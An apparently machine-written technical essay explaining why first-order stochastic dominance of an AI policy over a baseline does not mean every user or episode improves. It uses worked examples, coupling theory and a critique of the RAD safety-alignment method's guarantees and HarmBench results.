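# Stochastic dominance over a baseline versus improvement for every episode or user

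## Two meanings of "better than the baseline"

First-order stochastic dominance is a relation between two probability distributions of outcomes. One distribution dominates another if an outcome above any given threshold is at least as likely under the first as under the second, and more likely for at least one threshold. Economists use the relation to rank lotteries, and machine-learning researchers now use it to compare an AI system with the version it would replace. A stricter comparison requires every conversation, or every user, to do at least as well under the new system as under the old. A new system can pass the first test even if most users do worse than before, because a distribution shows how many users got each score but not which users they were.

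### Policies, episodes and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest example. It reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It might learn the policy "on below 70, off otherwise." A policy may also be random, assigning a probability to each action. Language models are random policies because they assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow the text so far, and the software draws one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore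 uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably.

An *episode* is one complete run of a policy. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. For a chatbot, an episode is sometimes a whole conversation. But in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, Lambert counts one prompt plus one answer as a full episode, since the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

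The *return* is the total score of an episode, and higher is better. For the thermostat, it is the number of time steps the room spends near 70°F. (Designers often discount later rewards, but in RLHF they usually don't, and a single score for the whole answer serves as the return.) Some safety researchers score harm instead and call it a *cost*, which is a return with the sign reversed.

A policy has a distribution of returns because the prompts or the weather vary and the policy itself may be random. Most reinforcement learning reduces that distribution to its average, the expected return, and tries to increase it.

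The *baseline*, or reference policy, is the existing policy against which a new one is compared. It is usually already in use, and a cautious designer can fall back on it. Under the rule stated in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a designer adopts a new policy only after certifying, with high probability, that it outperforms the baseline. The algorithm in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how often each combination of situation and action appears in the recorded data, and copies the baseline wherever the count is too low. In language-model training, the baseline is often the same model at an earlier stage. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use by default the model after it has learned to imitate human answers but before any reinforcement learning.

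### The definition of dominance

To compare two distributions in full, we can use their *cumulative distribution functions*. A policy's function, $F(x)$, is the probability that its return is $x$ or less. If three users in ten have a return of 3 or less, then $F(3) = 0.3$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. When higher returns are better, a lower $F(x)$ is better, because fewer outcomes are at or below $x$.

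The new policy first-order stochastically dominates the baseline when

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \le F_{\text{base}}(x) \text{ for every } x, \quad \text{with } F_{\text{new}}(x) < F_{\text{base}}(x) \text{ for some } x.$$

On a graph, the new policy's curve never rises above the baseline's and somewhere runs below it. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, a philosophical defence of dominance as a rule for choosing under risk, equivalently requires that the dominating option be at least as likely to yield any given payoff or more, and strictly more likely for some payoff. Definitions differ on where the inequality must be strict. *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), lecture notes for a Princeton economics course, requires strict inequality throughout the interior of the range, except at isolated points. That suits smooth distributions of wealth. Benchmark scores and user ratings come in steps,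 and the two curves often coincide between steps, so it is more useful here to require strict inequality only somewhere in the range.

Chittepu and colleagues also use an equivalent definition based on quantiles. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the score at the top of the lowest share $q$ of outcomes, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median. The new system dominates when $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \ge Q_{\text{base}}(q)$ for every $q$, with strict inequality for at least one. For two lists of equal length, this can be checked by sorting each list from worst to best, then comparing the worst score with the worst, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. The new list dominates if its score is at least as high in every comparison and higher in at least one.

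Dominance requires a good deal more than a higher average. Suppose the baseline scores are 1, 2, ..., 10, and a new policy turns the 1 into 0.5 and the 10 into 20. The average rises by 0.95, but the new policy doesn't dominate, because a score of 0.5 or less was impossible before and now has probability 0.1. The baseline doesn't dominate either. Many pairs of policies are incomparable in this way, so dominance is a fairly demanding condition. Perhaps that is why people are tempted to read more into it than its definition contains.

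### Ten users in two worlds

Ten users score 1, 2, ..., 10 under the baseline. Under the new policy, the scores are 1.5, 2.5, ..., 10.5. This could happen in different ways. For example, in the shifted world, every user gains 0.5. In the reshuffled world, the user who scored 1 rises to 10.5, and each of the other nine loses 0.5.

| Baseline score | New score, shifted world | Change | New score, reshuffled world | Change |
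|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 10.5 | +9.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 9.5 | +0.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 10.5 | +0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The two columns of new scores hold the same ten numbers, so their histograms are identical. The average gain is 0.5 in both worlds. In the reshuffled world, one user gains 9.5 and nine lose 0.5 each, for a net gain of 5 points across ten users. The new policy also dominates the baseline in both worlds. At $x = 3$, for instance, three users score at or below the mark under the baseline and two do under the new policy. The new curve runs 0.1 below the old one from each whole number up to the next half, and the curves coincide from there to the next whole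 number. But the *fraction made worse*, the share of users whose outcome is worse than it would have been under the baseline, is 0 in the shifted world and 0.9 in the reshuffled world.

Any statistic that depends only on the two histograms is the same in these worlds, including the median, the worst score and the number of users above any given mark. Dominance also depends only on the histograms, a property called *anonymity*. The worlds differ in which new score goes with which old one, a pairing that probability theorists call a coupling.

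If no user's score falls and at least one rises, the number of users above any given threshold can't go down, and for some threshold it goes up, so the new distribution of scores dominates the baseline. The converse doesn't hold, so people are wrong to read "the distribution of outcomes is better" as "each outcome is better".

Talk of quantiles makes the mistake especially easy, because it is easy to confuse a rank with the person who holds it. In the reshuffled world, the fifth-lowest score rises from 5 to 5.5, but the user who had the 5 now has 4.5, and the 5.5 belongs to someone who had 6. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, warns that quantile effects hold "for a given quantile, not an individual at that quantile." The same caution applies when Chittepu and colleagues write that their training constraint encourages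 "uniform improvement across quantiles". Their cost distribution pools the results of drawing a prompt at random and then an answer, so "uniform" refers to ranks in the pool and would describe the reshuffled world as well as the shifted one.

"Harm" is also ambiguous. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a procedure that draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its selection rule raises N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the existing policy is positive, and the paper calls the resulting theorem a "no-harm guarantee". The theorem covers only the policy's average score, in the limit of large samples, which is an even weaker guarantee than dominance. A policy that produced the reshuffled world would satisfy it, even with nine users in ten worse off. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a statistics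 paper on the effects of proposed changes, applies the word to individuals. A change harms someone who would have had the good outcome under the status quo but has the bad one under the change. Both usages are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the phrase "no harm" can't tell which is meant.

The phrase "with high probability" can be misread in a similar way. The mistake rate in *Policy Learning with Abstention* is the probability that the method returns a policy worse than the baseline. A 95 per cent guarantee of improvement therefore leaves a 5 per cent chance that misleading data results in a worse policy, and does not mean that 95 per cent of users benefit.

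The same distinction applies when only one person is involved. Tarsney imagines a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails; the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. Each has a one-half chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2, so the Tails ticket stochastically dominates. But if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays nothing and the Heads ticket pays $1. The cases here are possible states of the world, and the Tails ticket lacks *statewise dominance*, which requires an option to do at least as well as the other in every state and better in some.

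### Each what?

A claim that "each outcome is better" is incomplete unless it specifies what the outcomes belong to. EGAP notes that the "individual" in an individual effect could be a person, a household or a city. For AI systems, there are four main candidates.

The finest unit of comparison is the single episode. A policy does at least as well as the baseline in every episode only if no conversation would have gone better under the baseline. This condition is very hard to satisfy when policies are random, and hard even to define, because the same model can answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next.

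The *prompt* is a less strict unit of comparison, because we can average over the answers a model might give to it. Suppose the baseline answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and the new model 80 per cent. The new model is better on that prompt, but if we run each model once, independently, there is still a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the baseline is right and the new model is wrong.

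The natural measure for a *user* is the expected score over everything that person asks. If this score is at least as high as before for every user, the new policy achieves *per-user expected improvement*, though some of a user's conversations may go worse. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement.

Finally, one can compare averages over the members of a *group*, such as speakers of one language or patients with one condition. The choice of groups can determine the result. In the reshuffled world, the five users with the lowest baseline scores gain 1.5 on average, even though four of them lose, while the top five lose 0.5 on average. However the ten users are split into two groups, the group containing the one user who gains improves on average and the other gets worse.

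If every prompt has at least as high an expected score as under the baseline, so does every user, and if every user does, so does every group. This assumes that users keep asking the same mix of questions and that groups keep the same members. The reverse does not hold, because a group's average can rise while some of its users do worse, and a user's average can rise while some of their prompts do worse.

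A dominance claim also needs to specify the unit its distribution counts. Suppose one user of a service holds 90 conversations and ten others hold one each. Under the baseline, the heavy user's conversations all score 5 and the others' all score 6. Under the new policy, the heavy user's all score 6 and the others' all score 5. If we count conversations, the number of 6s rises from 10 to 90 out of 100, so the new policy dominates. If we count users, the number with a 6 falls from ten to one out of eleven, so the baseline dominates.

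## What dominance over a baseline guarantees

If the new policy's scores dominate the baseline's for a chosen unit, the new policy does no worse on most of the measures safety researchers report, such as how often harm exceeds a given level and how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are on average. None of these measures compares a user's outcome under the new policy with the same user's outcome under the baseline.

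### Three equivalent forms

Write $R$ for a policy's return. To keep the algebra short, let two identical distributions count as dominating each other, as MIT's lecture notes for *Microeconomic Theory III* (2010) do. Then the threshold and quantile conditions given earlier are equivalent to each other and to a third condition, on utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(R_{\text{new}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(R_{\text{base}})] \quad \text{for every non-decreasing function } u.$$

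A utility function $u$ turns a score into a value. "Non-decreasing" means that a higher score never has a lower value.

The threshold and quantile forms are equivalent. Both describe the same cumulative curves, and $Q(q)$ is the score at which a curve first reaches height $q$. If the new curve is never above the baseline curve, then the baseline curve has reached $q$ wherever the new one has, so $Q_{\text{base}}(q) \le Q_{\text{new}}(q)$. Conversely, suppose the new curve is higher at some score $x^*$, and let $q$ be its height there. The new curve has reached $q$ by $x^*$ and the baseline curve hasn't, so $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le x^* < Q_{\text{base}}(q)$, which violates the quantile condition.

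A utility function $u$ that equals 1 for scores above $x^*$ and 0 otherwise is non-decreasing, and its expected value is the chance of scoring above $x^*$, which is $1 - F(x^*)$. So if the new policy has at least as high an expected utility as the baseline for every non-decreasing $u$, it is also at least as likely to score above any threshold $x^*$.

The MIT notes prove the opposite direction by replacing each baseline outcome $x$ with the new policy's score at the same rank. By the quantile condition, the replacement is at least as large as $x$, so its utility is at least as high under any non-decreasing $u$. Together, the replacements have exactly the new policy's distribution, so expected utility can't fall. For the ten users who scored 1 to 10, the argument replaces 1 with 1.5, 2 with 2.5, and so on. These are the changes the users experience in the shifted world. Their changes in the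 reshuffled world are quite different, but the proof still holds because expected utility depends only on the list of new scores. If utility is the square of the score, for instance, average utility rises from 38.5 to 44.25 in both worlds.

The utility form is the most impressive of the three because evaluators don't have to agree on how bad each outcome is. One may think a score of 2 is nearly as bad as a 1, another may think it is twice as good, and both will prefer the new policy. But $u$ can depend only on the score, so the guarantee doesn't cover an evaluator who cares about each user's change from their old score. If losses count three times as much as gains, the shifted world totals +5 and the reshuffled world totals 9.5 − 13.5 = −4.

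### Consequences for harm

For costs the inequalities turn round. If $C$ is the cost of an episode, dominance by the new policy means

$$P(C_{\text{new}} > t) \le P(C_{\text{base}} > t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Whatever threshold a regulator sets for unacceptable harm, the new policy exceeds it no more often than the baseline does. Its average harm is also no higher, which is the utility condition with $u(x) = x$.

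Two standard measures of tail risk follow from the quantiles. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the cost quantile $Q_C(\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, nine outcomes in ten cost no more than this. *Expected shortfall*, which machine-learning papers usually call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the outcomes beyond that point:

$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

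Every cost quantile is at least as low under the new policy as under the baseline, so every value at risk and every average of quantiles is also at least as low.

Whether the converse holds depends on the measure. According to *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018), value at risk at all levels characterises first-order dominance, while expected shortfall at all levels characterises only *second-order* dominance. Second-order dominance is weaker because it requires higher expected utility only for evaluators who are risk-averse and prefer more to less. Suppose a baseline scores 1 or 9 with equal chance and a new policy scores 4 or 8 with equal chance. The new policy has a better average over the worst outcomes at every level, and a higher overall mean, but the chance of scoring above 8.5 drops from a half to zero. Improving expected shortfall at every level therefore does not establish first-order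 dominance, and improving it at a single level is weaker evidence still.

These guarantees are relative to the baseline. If the old model gave dangerous instructions in two conversations out of a hundred, a new model that dominates it may still do so in two out of a hundred.

### Anonymity in each form

Each form uses $F$, $Q$ or an expectation, and permuting the users' names changes none of these. In finance, this property is called law invariance. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) notes that value at risk and expected shortfall both have it, and that all commonly used risk measures in its setting respect first-order dominance.

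*Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) points out that any measure consistent with dominance must be law-invariant. If two policies have the same distribution, each weakly dominates the other, so a consistent measure must rate them equally. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) adds the converse for a standard class of financial risk measures: those that are law-invariant are consistent with dominance. This holds because anonymity and statewise dominance together imply dominance.

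Anonymity can be quite misleading in the tail. Under the baseline, the lowest fifth of the ten users score 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. In the reshuffled world, the two lowest scores are 1.5 and 2.5, an average of 2, so expected shortfall has improved. But the average rose because the user who had scored 1 left the tail. The two users now in it used to score 2 and 3, so each has lost half a point.

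### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues published Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that uses dominance in training language models. It modifies Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues that uses human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. Safe RLHF then maximises reward while holding the *average* cost below a limit. RAD keeps both models but constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

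To obtain that distribution, the training program draws prompts, samples two answers to each, computes each answer's cost with the cost model, and pools the costs from all processors. It then sorts the pooled costs to find the quantiles, without keeping track of which prompt each cost came from.

Not every method pools costs across prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF, due to Chaudhary and colleagues, that computes CVaR within each prompt and then averages over prompts. This protects against unlucky answers to a given question. When costs are pooled, the tail may instead consist mostly of answers to a few difficult questions. Neither approach protects every prompt. Suppose the baseline always incurs a cost of 10 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, and a new policy always incurs 0 on A and 9 on B. The pooled costs improve from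 {0, 10} to {0, 9}, and the average of the within-prompt CVaRs falls from 5 to 4.5, although B has become much worse.

#### The quantile gaps

RAD compares the two pools by adding up quantile gaps. Let the *savings* be the total of the gaps where the new policy is cheaper, and the *excess* the total where it is dearer:

$$S = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+ dq, \qquad E = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{new}}(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+ dq.$$

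The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The average cost falls by $S - E$. The new policy dominates the reference exactly when $E = 0$, and the dominance is strict if $S > 0$ as well.

We might therefore expect a dominance constraint to keep $E$ at or near zero. RAD's constraint is instead $S \ge \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a target the designer sets. It requires enough savings somewhere and puts no limit on the excess. Take four equally likely costs:

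| Rank | Reference cost | New cost | Saving | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | −20 | −60 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dearest | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Here $S = 50/4 = 12.5$, which satisfies a target of 10, while $E = 30/4 = 7.5$. The average cost falls by 5, but the worst outcome is much worse, so the new policy doesn't dominate the baseline. If the highest cost were 100 instead of 50, the constraint would still hold but the average would rise.

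On paper, the unweighted constraint is therefore weaker than the one it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues observed an average cost of about 0 for the reference and set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to match $\kappa = 10$. Any policy that meets that limit has $S - E \ge 10$, so it also has $S \ge 10$, but a policy can have $S \ge 10$ without meeting the limit, as the table shows.

Training might still shrink the excess. Chittepu and colleagues compute $S$ as an *optimal transport* problem, which finds the matching between two sets of costs that minimizes a total penalty, and they smooth it slightly so that it has usable gradients. The matching ignores prompts, so it doesn't restore the lost labels. Leaving the smoothing aside, each answer gets a bonus that depends on how many quantiles its cost falls at or below, counting only quantiles where the new policy's cost is already lower than the reference's.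 An answer whose cost is above all of these quantiles gets no bonus, whether that cost is 50 or 500. Training shifts probability from it to lower-cost answers, which puts some indirect pressure on the excess. But no term in the objective measures the excess, and the pressure weakens once the cost reductions pass the target.

#### Spectral risk measures

RAD can also weight the quantiles unequally. A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of cost quantiles,

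$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq,$$

where the weights total 1 and never decrease towards the costly end. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst tenth gives CVaR at level 0.9. A medical service might want most of the weight on the worst answers, and a general assistant might not.

Let $S_w$ and $E_w$ be the savings and the excess with the same weights applied. Then

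$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_{\text{new}}) = S_w - E_w,$$

because each quantile gap is either a saving or an excess. If training achieves $S_w \ge \kappa$, the new risk satisfies

$$\rho_w(C_{\text{new}}) \le \rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa + E_w.$$

So the chosen risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if $E_w = 0$, and still falls if $E_w$ is smaller than $\kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues state the same condition, writing that the constraint guarantees improvement "provided reverse violations vanish", and add that in practice the excess typically approaches zero near convergence.

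Even $E_w = 0$ may not mean dominance, because $E_w$ covers only quantiles with positive weight. Under the CVaR weighting, the cheapest nine-tenths of answers could all become more expensive without changing $E_w$.

### How the trained models performed

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. The result was their reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and for harm. They then trained the reference model with Safe RLHF and with each of seven variants of RAD, using three random seeds for each method.

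The table shows averages over the three runs. The linear, Wang, exponential and power variants put more weight on higher-cost quantiles, while the uniform variant weights every quantile equally. HarmBench is a separate collection of harmful requests that none of the models had trained on. GPT-4o-mini compared two models' answers to each HarmBench request and decided which was less harmful.

| Model | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench against the reference: less harmful / tie / more harmful | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: less harmful / tie / more harmful |
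|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 68.1 / 20.4 / 11.5 | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 67.1 / 7.8 / 25.1 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 76.6 / 10.6 / 12.7 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 72.9 / 15.7 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 75.3 / 12.3 / 12.4 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 67.3 / 13.4 / 19.3 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
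| RAD, exponential | 96% | 74.7 / 12.6 / 12.7 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| RAD, power | 96% | 71.0 / 14.8 / 14.1 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |

Every trained model gave far more safe answers than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models give a higher proportion of safe answers than both baselines, but the uniform and VaR variants averaged slightly less than Safe RLHF and varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 5 and 10 points). The CVaR variant was the safest, with a proportion of safe answers within a point of 97 per cent in every run. But it was less helpful than Safe RLHF, as were the VaR and linear variants, measured by how often the reward model scored their answers higher. The other four variants were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

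The cost model that supplied the training signal also classified the BeaverTails answers as safe or unsafe, so these percentages partly measure how well training optimized for that model's scores. They also test dominance at only one threshold, while dominance requires the cumulative cost curves to be in the right order at every threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which uses cost models of the same kind, counts an answer as safe if its cost is at most 0, so the share of safe answers is the height of the cumulative cost curve at 0.

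Chittepu and colleagues compare whole distributions, but they report the *net* gap, which is savings minus excess. Without weights, this equals the difference in average cost. The uniform variant has a net gap of +147 against the reference, on an unnormalised scale. Dominance requires no excess, but a gap of 147 could come from savings of 147 with no excess or from savings of 160 with an excess of 13.

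The net gaps can rule dominance out, though. The CVaR variant has a higher average cost than Safe RLHF (a net gap of −12.5) but a lower cost in the weighted tail (+56.6). A dominating policy can't have a higher average cost or a higher tail cost (expected shortfall), so neither model dominates the other, and they are incomparable by the standard RAD is named after.

### How much of the 25.1 per cent is noise?

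The uniform variant gave the less harmful answer on 67.1 per cent of HarmBench prompts and the more harmful one on 25.1 per cent. It may not actually be worse on all of the prompts it lost. On some, it might be safer on average but have drawn one of its worse answers, or the judge might have picked the wrong answer.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives an idea of how large the sampling noise is. Larsen sent four models 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, repeating each request five times at each of several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of RAD's base model, the label changed at least once across the five runs on 22.8 per cent of requests at temperature 1 and 9.2 per cent at temperature 0.

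Two answers to a prompt will differ less often than five. At temperature 1, an average of 93.2 per cent of the five answers shared the most common label, which implies that two answers would disagree on roughly 11 or 12 per cent of prompts. The second answer would be the worse one in half of those cases, so a model compared with itself would appear worse on about 6 per cent of prompts, or about 2 per cent at temperature 0. The figure may be higher for RAD's reference, because Larsen found that labels were less stable on prompts where a model complied more often, and the reference complies often.

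Judge error could be larger. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, compared language-model judges with trained human annotators on 2,303 pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the humans on 69 per cent of pairs, with ties allowed. It changed only 1.6 per cent of its votes when asked again, so repeating the test wouldn't remove most of its mistakes. Swapping the order of the answers moved a model's win rate by 23 points, and adding only an apology to the start of answers moved it by 12. The same judge did better on single answers in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), where it matched human labels on 93 per cent of 200 answers. In 13 of its 14 errors, it called an unsafe answer safe. Comparing answers may be harder because the two answers in many pairs are about equally harmful.

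Suppose that, leaving ties aside, the judge reverses the true order in a fixed share of the remaining pairs. If it reverses 10 per cent of them, the true share of losses is about 20 per cent of prompts, rather than 25.1 per cent. If it reverses 20 per cent, the true share is about 11 per cent, and at 27 per cent there are no true losses. The judge disagrees with people on 31 per cent of pairs, but some of those disagreements are between a tie and a choice, so its reversal rate is lower than 31 per cent and may not explain all the losses.

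The other rows of the table give a better estimate. The CVaR variant and Safe RLHF were compared with the same reference, on the same prompts and by the same judge, and lost on only 11.4 and 11.5 per cent. Those figures include both noise and any real losses. If noise affects the uniform variant about equally, it explains at most about 11 of the 25.1 points, so at least about 14 are real losses. This estimate is rough because the uniform variant's losses had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across three runs, and the judge's biases might affect that variant more, for example if it apologises less when refusing. Still, probably about half of its losses, or more, were real.

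Even if the losses on 14 per cent of prompts were real, they would be compatible with dominance, which allows answers to individual prompts to be worse than the baseline's. But the win-loss count wouldn't establish dominance, because it doesn't record how harmful each answer was and HarmBench differs from the training prompts.

### Other learning methods that use dominance

*Beyond Expectations* (Cen et al.) offers a general framework for learning with stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) measures a candidate policy's worst dominance gap relative to the incumbent across several objectives. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises dominance violations when inferring an expert's goals from behaviour.

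Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, apply dominance to each user separately instead of to a pool. Their method moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the new output at least as high, so no user's expected reward can fall, whatever reward function produces that user's ranking. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to cross a plane, with two users who liked short routes, one of whom also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions.

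One experiment compared 100 routes from the improved policy with 100 from the original. When the routes were paired to favour the improved policy, one user preferred its route in 100 per cent of pairs and the other in 98.8 per cent. When the pairs were not chosen this way, the users preferred the improved policy's route only 69.2 and 72.1 per cent of the time.

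## Dominance as improvement under some pairing of outcomes

In the robot experiment, the share of pairs that favoured the improved policy depended on how the experimenters paired the routes. Dominance does not specify a pairing either. By Strassen's theorem, whenever a new policy dominates the baseline, we can pair their outcomes so that no pair shows a loss, even if most users did worse under the new policy.

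### States and couplings

A *state of the world* specifies everything that affects an outcome, including which user arrives, what they ask, and how every random draw turns out. Each policy's return is then a function of the state $s$, and the new policy statewise dominates the baseline if $R_{\text{new}}(s) \ge R_{\text{base}}(s)$ for every $s$, with strict inequality for at least one.

The definition only makes sense if both returns depend on the same state. Two lottery tickets on one coin toss do, but two runs of a language model may not unless an engineer links them, for instance with a shared random seed.

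Two distributions don't specify which of their outcomes occur in the same state, so comparing them case by case also requires a coupling. Roch (2023), in *Modern Discrete Probability*, defines a coupling as a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes whose marginals are the two given distributions, so the first outcome in each pair follows one distribution and the second follows the other.

Roch's simplest example couples two yes-or-no variables. These could be whether the baseline and the new model answer a question correctly, which the baseline does 60 per cent of the time and the new model 80 per cent. The two runs could be independent. One random number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, could instead decide both, with the baseline right when $U \le 0.6$ and the new model right when $U \le 0.8$. Roch calls this the monotone coupling. We could also keep the baseline's rule and make the new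 model right when $U > 0.2$, so that the new model is wrong only when the baseline is right.

| Pairing | Both right | Only new right | Only baseline right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Monotone | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Opposed | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

In every row the baseline is right 60 per cent of the time and the new model 80 per cent. The chance that the update turns a right answer into a wrong one is 12 per cent, zero or 20 per cent, and we can't tell which from the two accuracy figures.

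### Strassen's theorem

Let $X$ be the new policy's return and $Y$ the baseline's, and again let two identical distributions count as dominating each other. For real-valued outcomes, the theorem is:

$$X \text{ dominates } Y \iff \text{some coupling } (\hat X, \hat Y) \text{ has } P(\hat X \ge \hat Y) = 1.$$

To prove it from right to left, suppose that such a coupling exists. Whenever $\hat Y$ is above a threshold $t$, so is $\hat X$. Hence

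$$P(Y > t) = P(\hat Y > t) \le P(\hat X > t) = P(X > t)$$

for every $t$, which is dominance.

From left to right, we have to build the coupling. Roch's proof draws one uniform random number $U$ and sets

$$\hat X = Q_X(U), \qquad \hat Y = Q_Y(U),$$

where $Q(u)$ is the lowest score $x$ with $F(x) \ge u$. In effect, $U$ picks a rank, and we look up each policy's score at that rank. With the ten users from earlier, $U = 0.37$ picks the fourth-lowest score, which is 4 under the baseline and 4.5 under the new policy.

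This construction is a coupling. By the definition of the quantile, $Q_X(u) \le x$ exactly when $u \le F_X(x)$. The probability that $U$ is at most $F_X(x)$ is $F_X(x)$, so $\hat X$ has the distribution of $X$. The same argument shows that $\hat Y$ has the distribution of $Y$.

No pair shows a loss, because the quantile form of dominance gives $Q_Y(U) \le Q_X(U)$ whatever $U$ is. That completes the proof.

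The name "Strassen's theorem" is a little generous, because Strassen's 1965 paper mentions the result only briefly, as one application of a more general theorem. Lindvall (1999) pointed this out in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, and also remarked that an easy proof seems to exist only when the set of outcomes is finite or lies on the real line. Scores are real numbers, so the easy proof is enough for most of what follows.

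There can be more than one pairing without losers. Suppose three users score 1, 2 and 3 under the baseline and the new scores are 2, 3 and 4. The quantile coupling raises everyone by 1. Another pairing leaves the 2 and the 3 unchanged and raises the 1 to 4. Lindvall proved that whenever dominance holds, some pairing without losers keeps as many outcomes unchanged as any pairing could. So even if we knew that nobody had lost, we couldn't tell from the distributions whether three users had gained 1 each or one had gained 3.

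### The pairing found in the world

The word "some" causes the confusion. The theorem guarantees that a pairing exists in which no outcome is worse than the baseline outcome it is paired with. The pairing users actually experience depends on the two policies and the people who use them, and the theorem does not determine it.

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten new scores to the ten users, one each, and exactly one has no losers. The user who had 10 must get the 10.5, because every other new score is lower. Then the user who had 9 must get the 9.5, and so on down to the bottom, which gives the shifted world. Under a random assignment, 4.5 users would lose on average. The reshuffled world is the only assignment with nine losers, so it is as unusual as the shifted world, but dominance gives no reason to expect either.

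Mathematical writing makes the slip easier. Once an author has established dominance, they may begin a proof with "we may assume that $X \ge Y$". This is harmless if the conclusion concerns each policy separately. Roch, for example, uses a coupling with $X \ge Y$ to prove the utility condition, which involves only $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$, and we can compute either without the other. But the fraction made worse, $P(X < Y)$, depends on how the two returns are actually paired, so we can't compute it from a coupling constructed for a proof.

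Economists use another equivalent form of dominance, which invites the same misreading. According to Range and Østerdal (2013), in *Checking Bivariate First Order Dominance*, one distribution dominates another exactly when we can turn the better one into the worse one by moving probability mass from better outcomes to worse outcomes. Equivalently, we can turn the worse one into the better one by moving mass upwards. These moves describe changes to a histogram, but they are easy to misread as people moving up when the distribution describes a population, because mass is then a share of people. In the reshuffled world, sliding each bar of the old histogram half a point to the right produces the new one, although nine of the ten people moved down.

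In *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, Tarp and Østerdal (2007) interpret the threshold condition to mean that the share of poor people is no larger, wherever one draws the poverty line. Who falls below the line may still change. With the line at 1.75, the one poor user in the reshuffled world scored 2 before, so they weren't poor.

#### Any number of users

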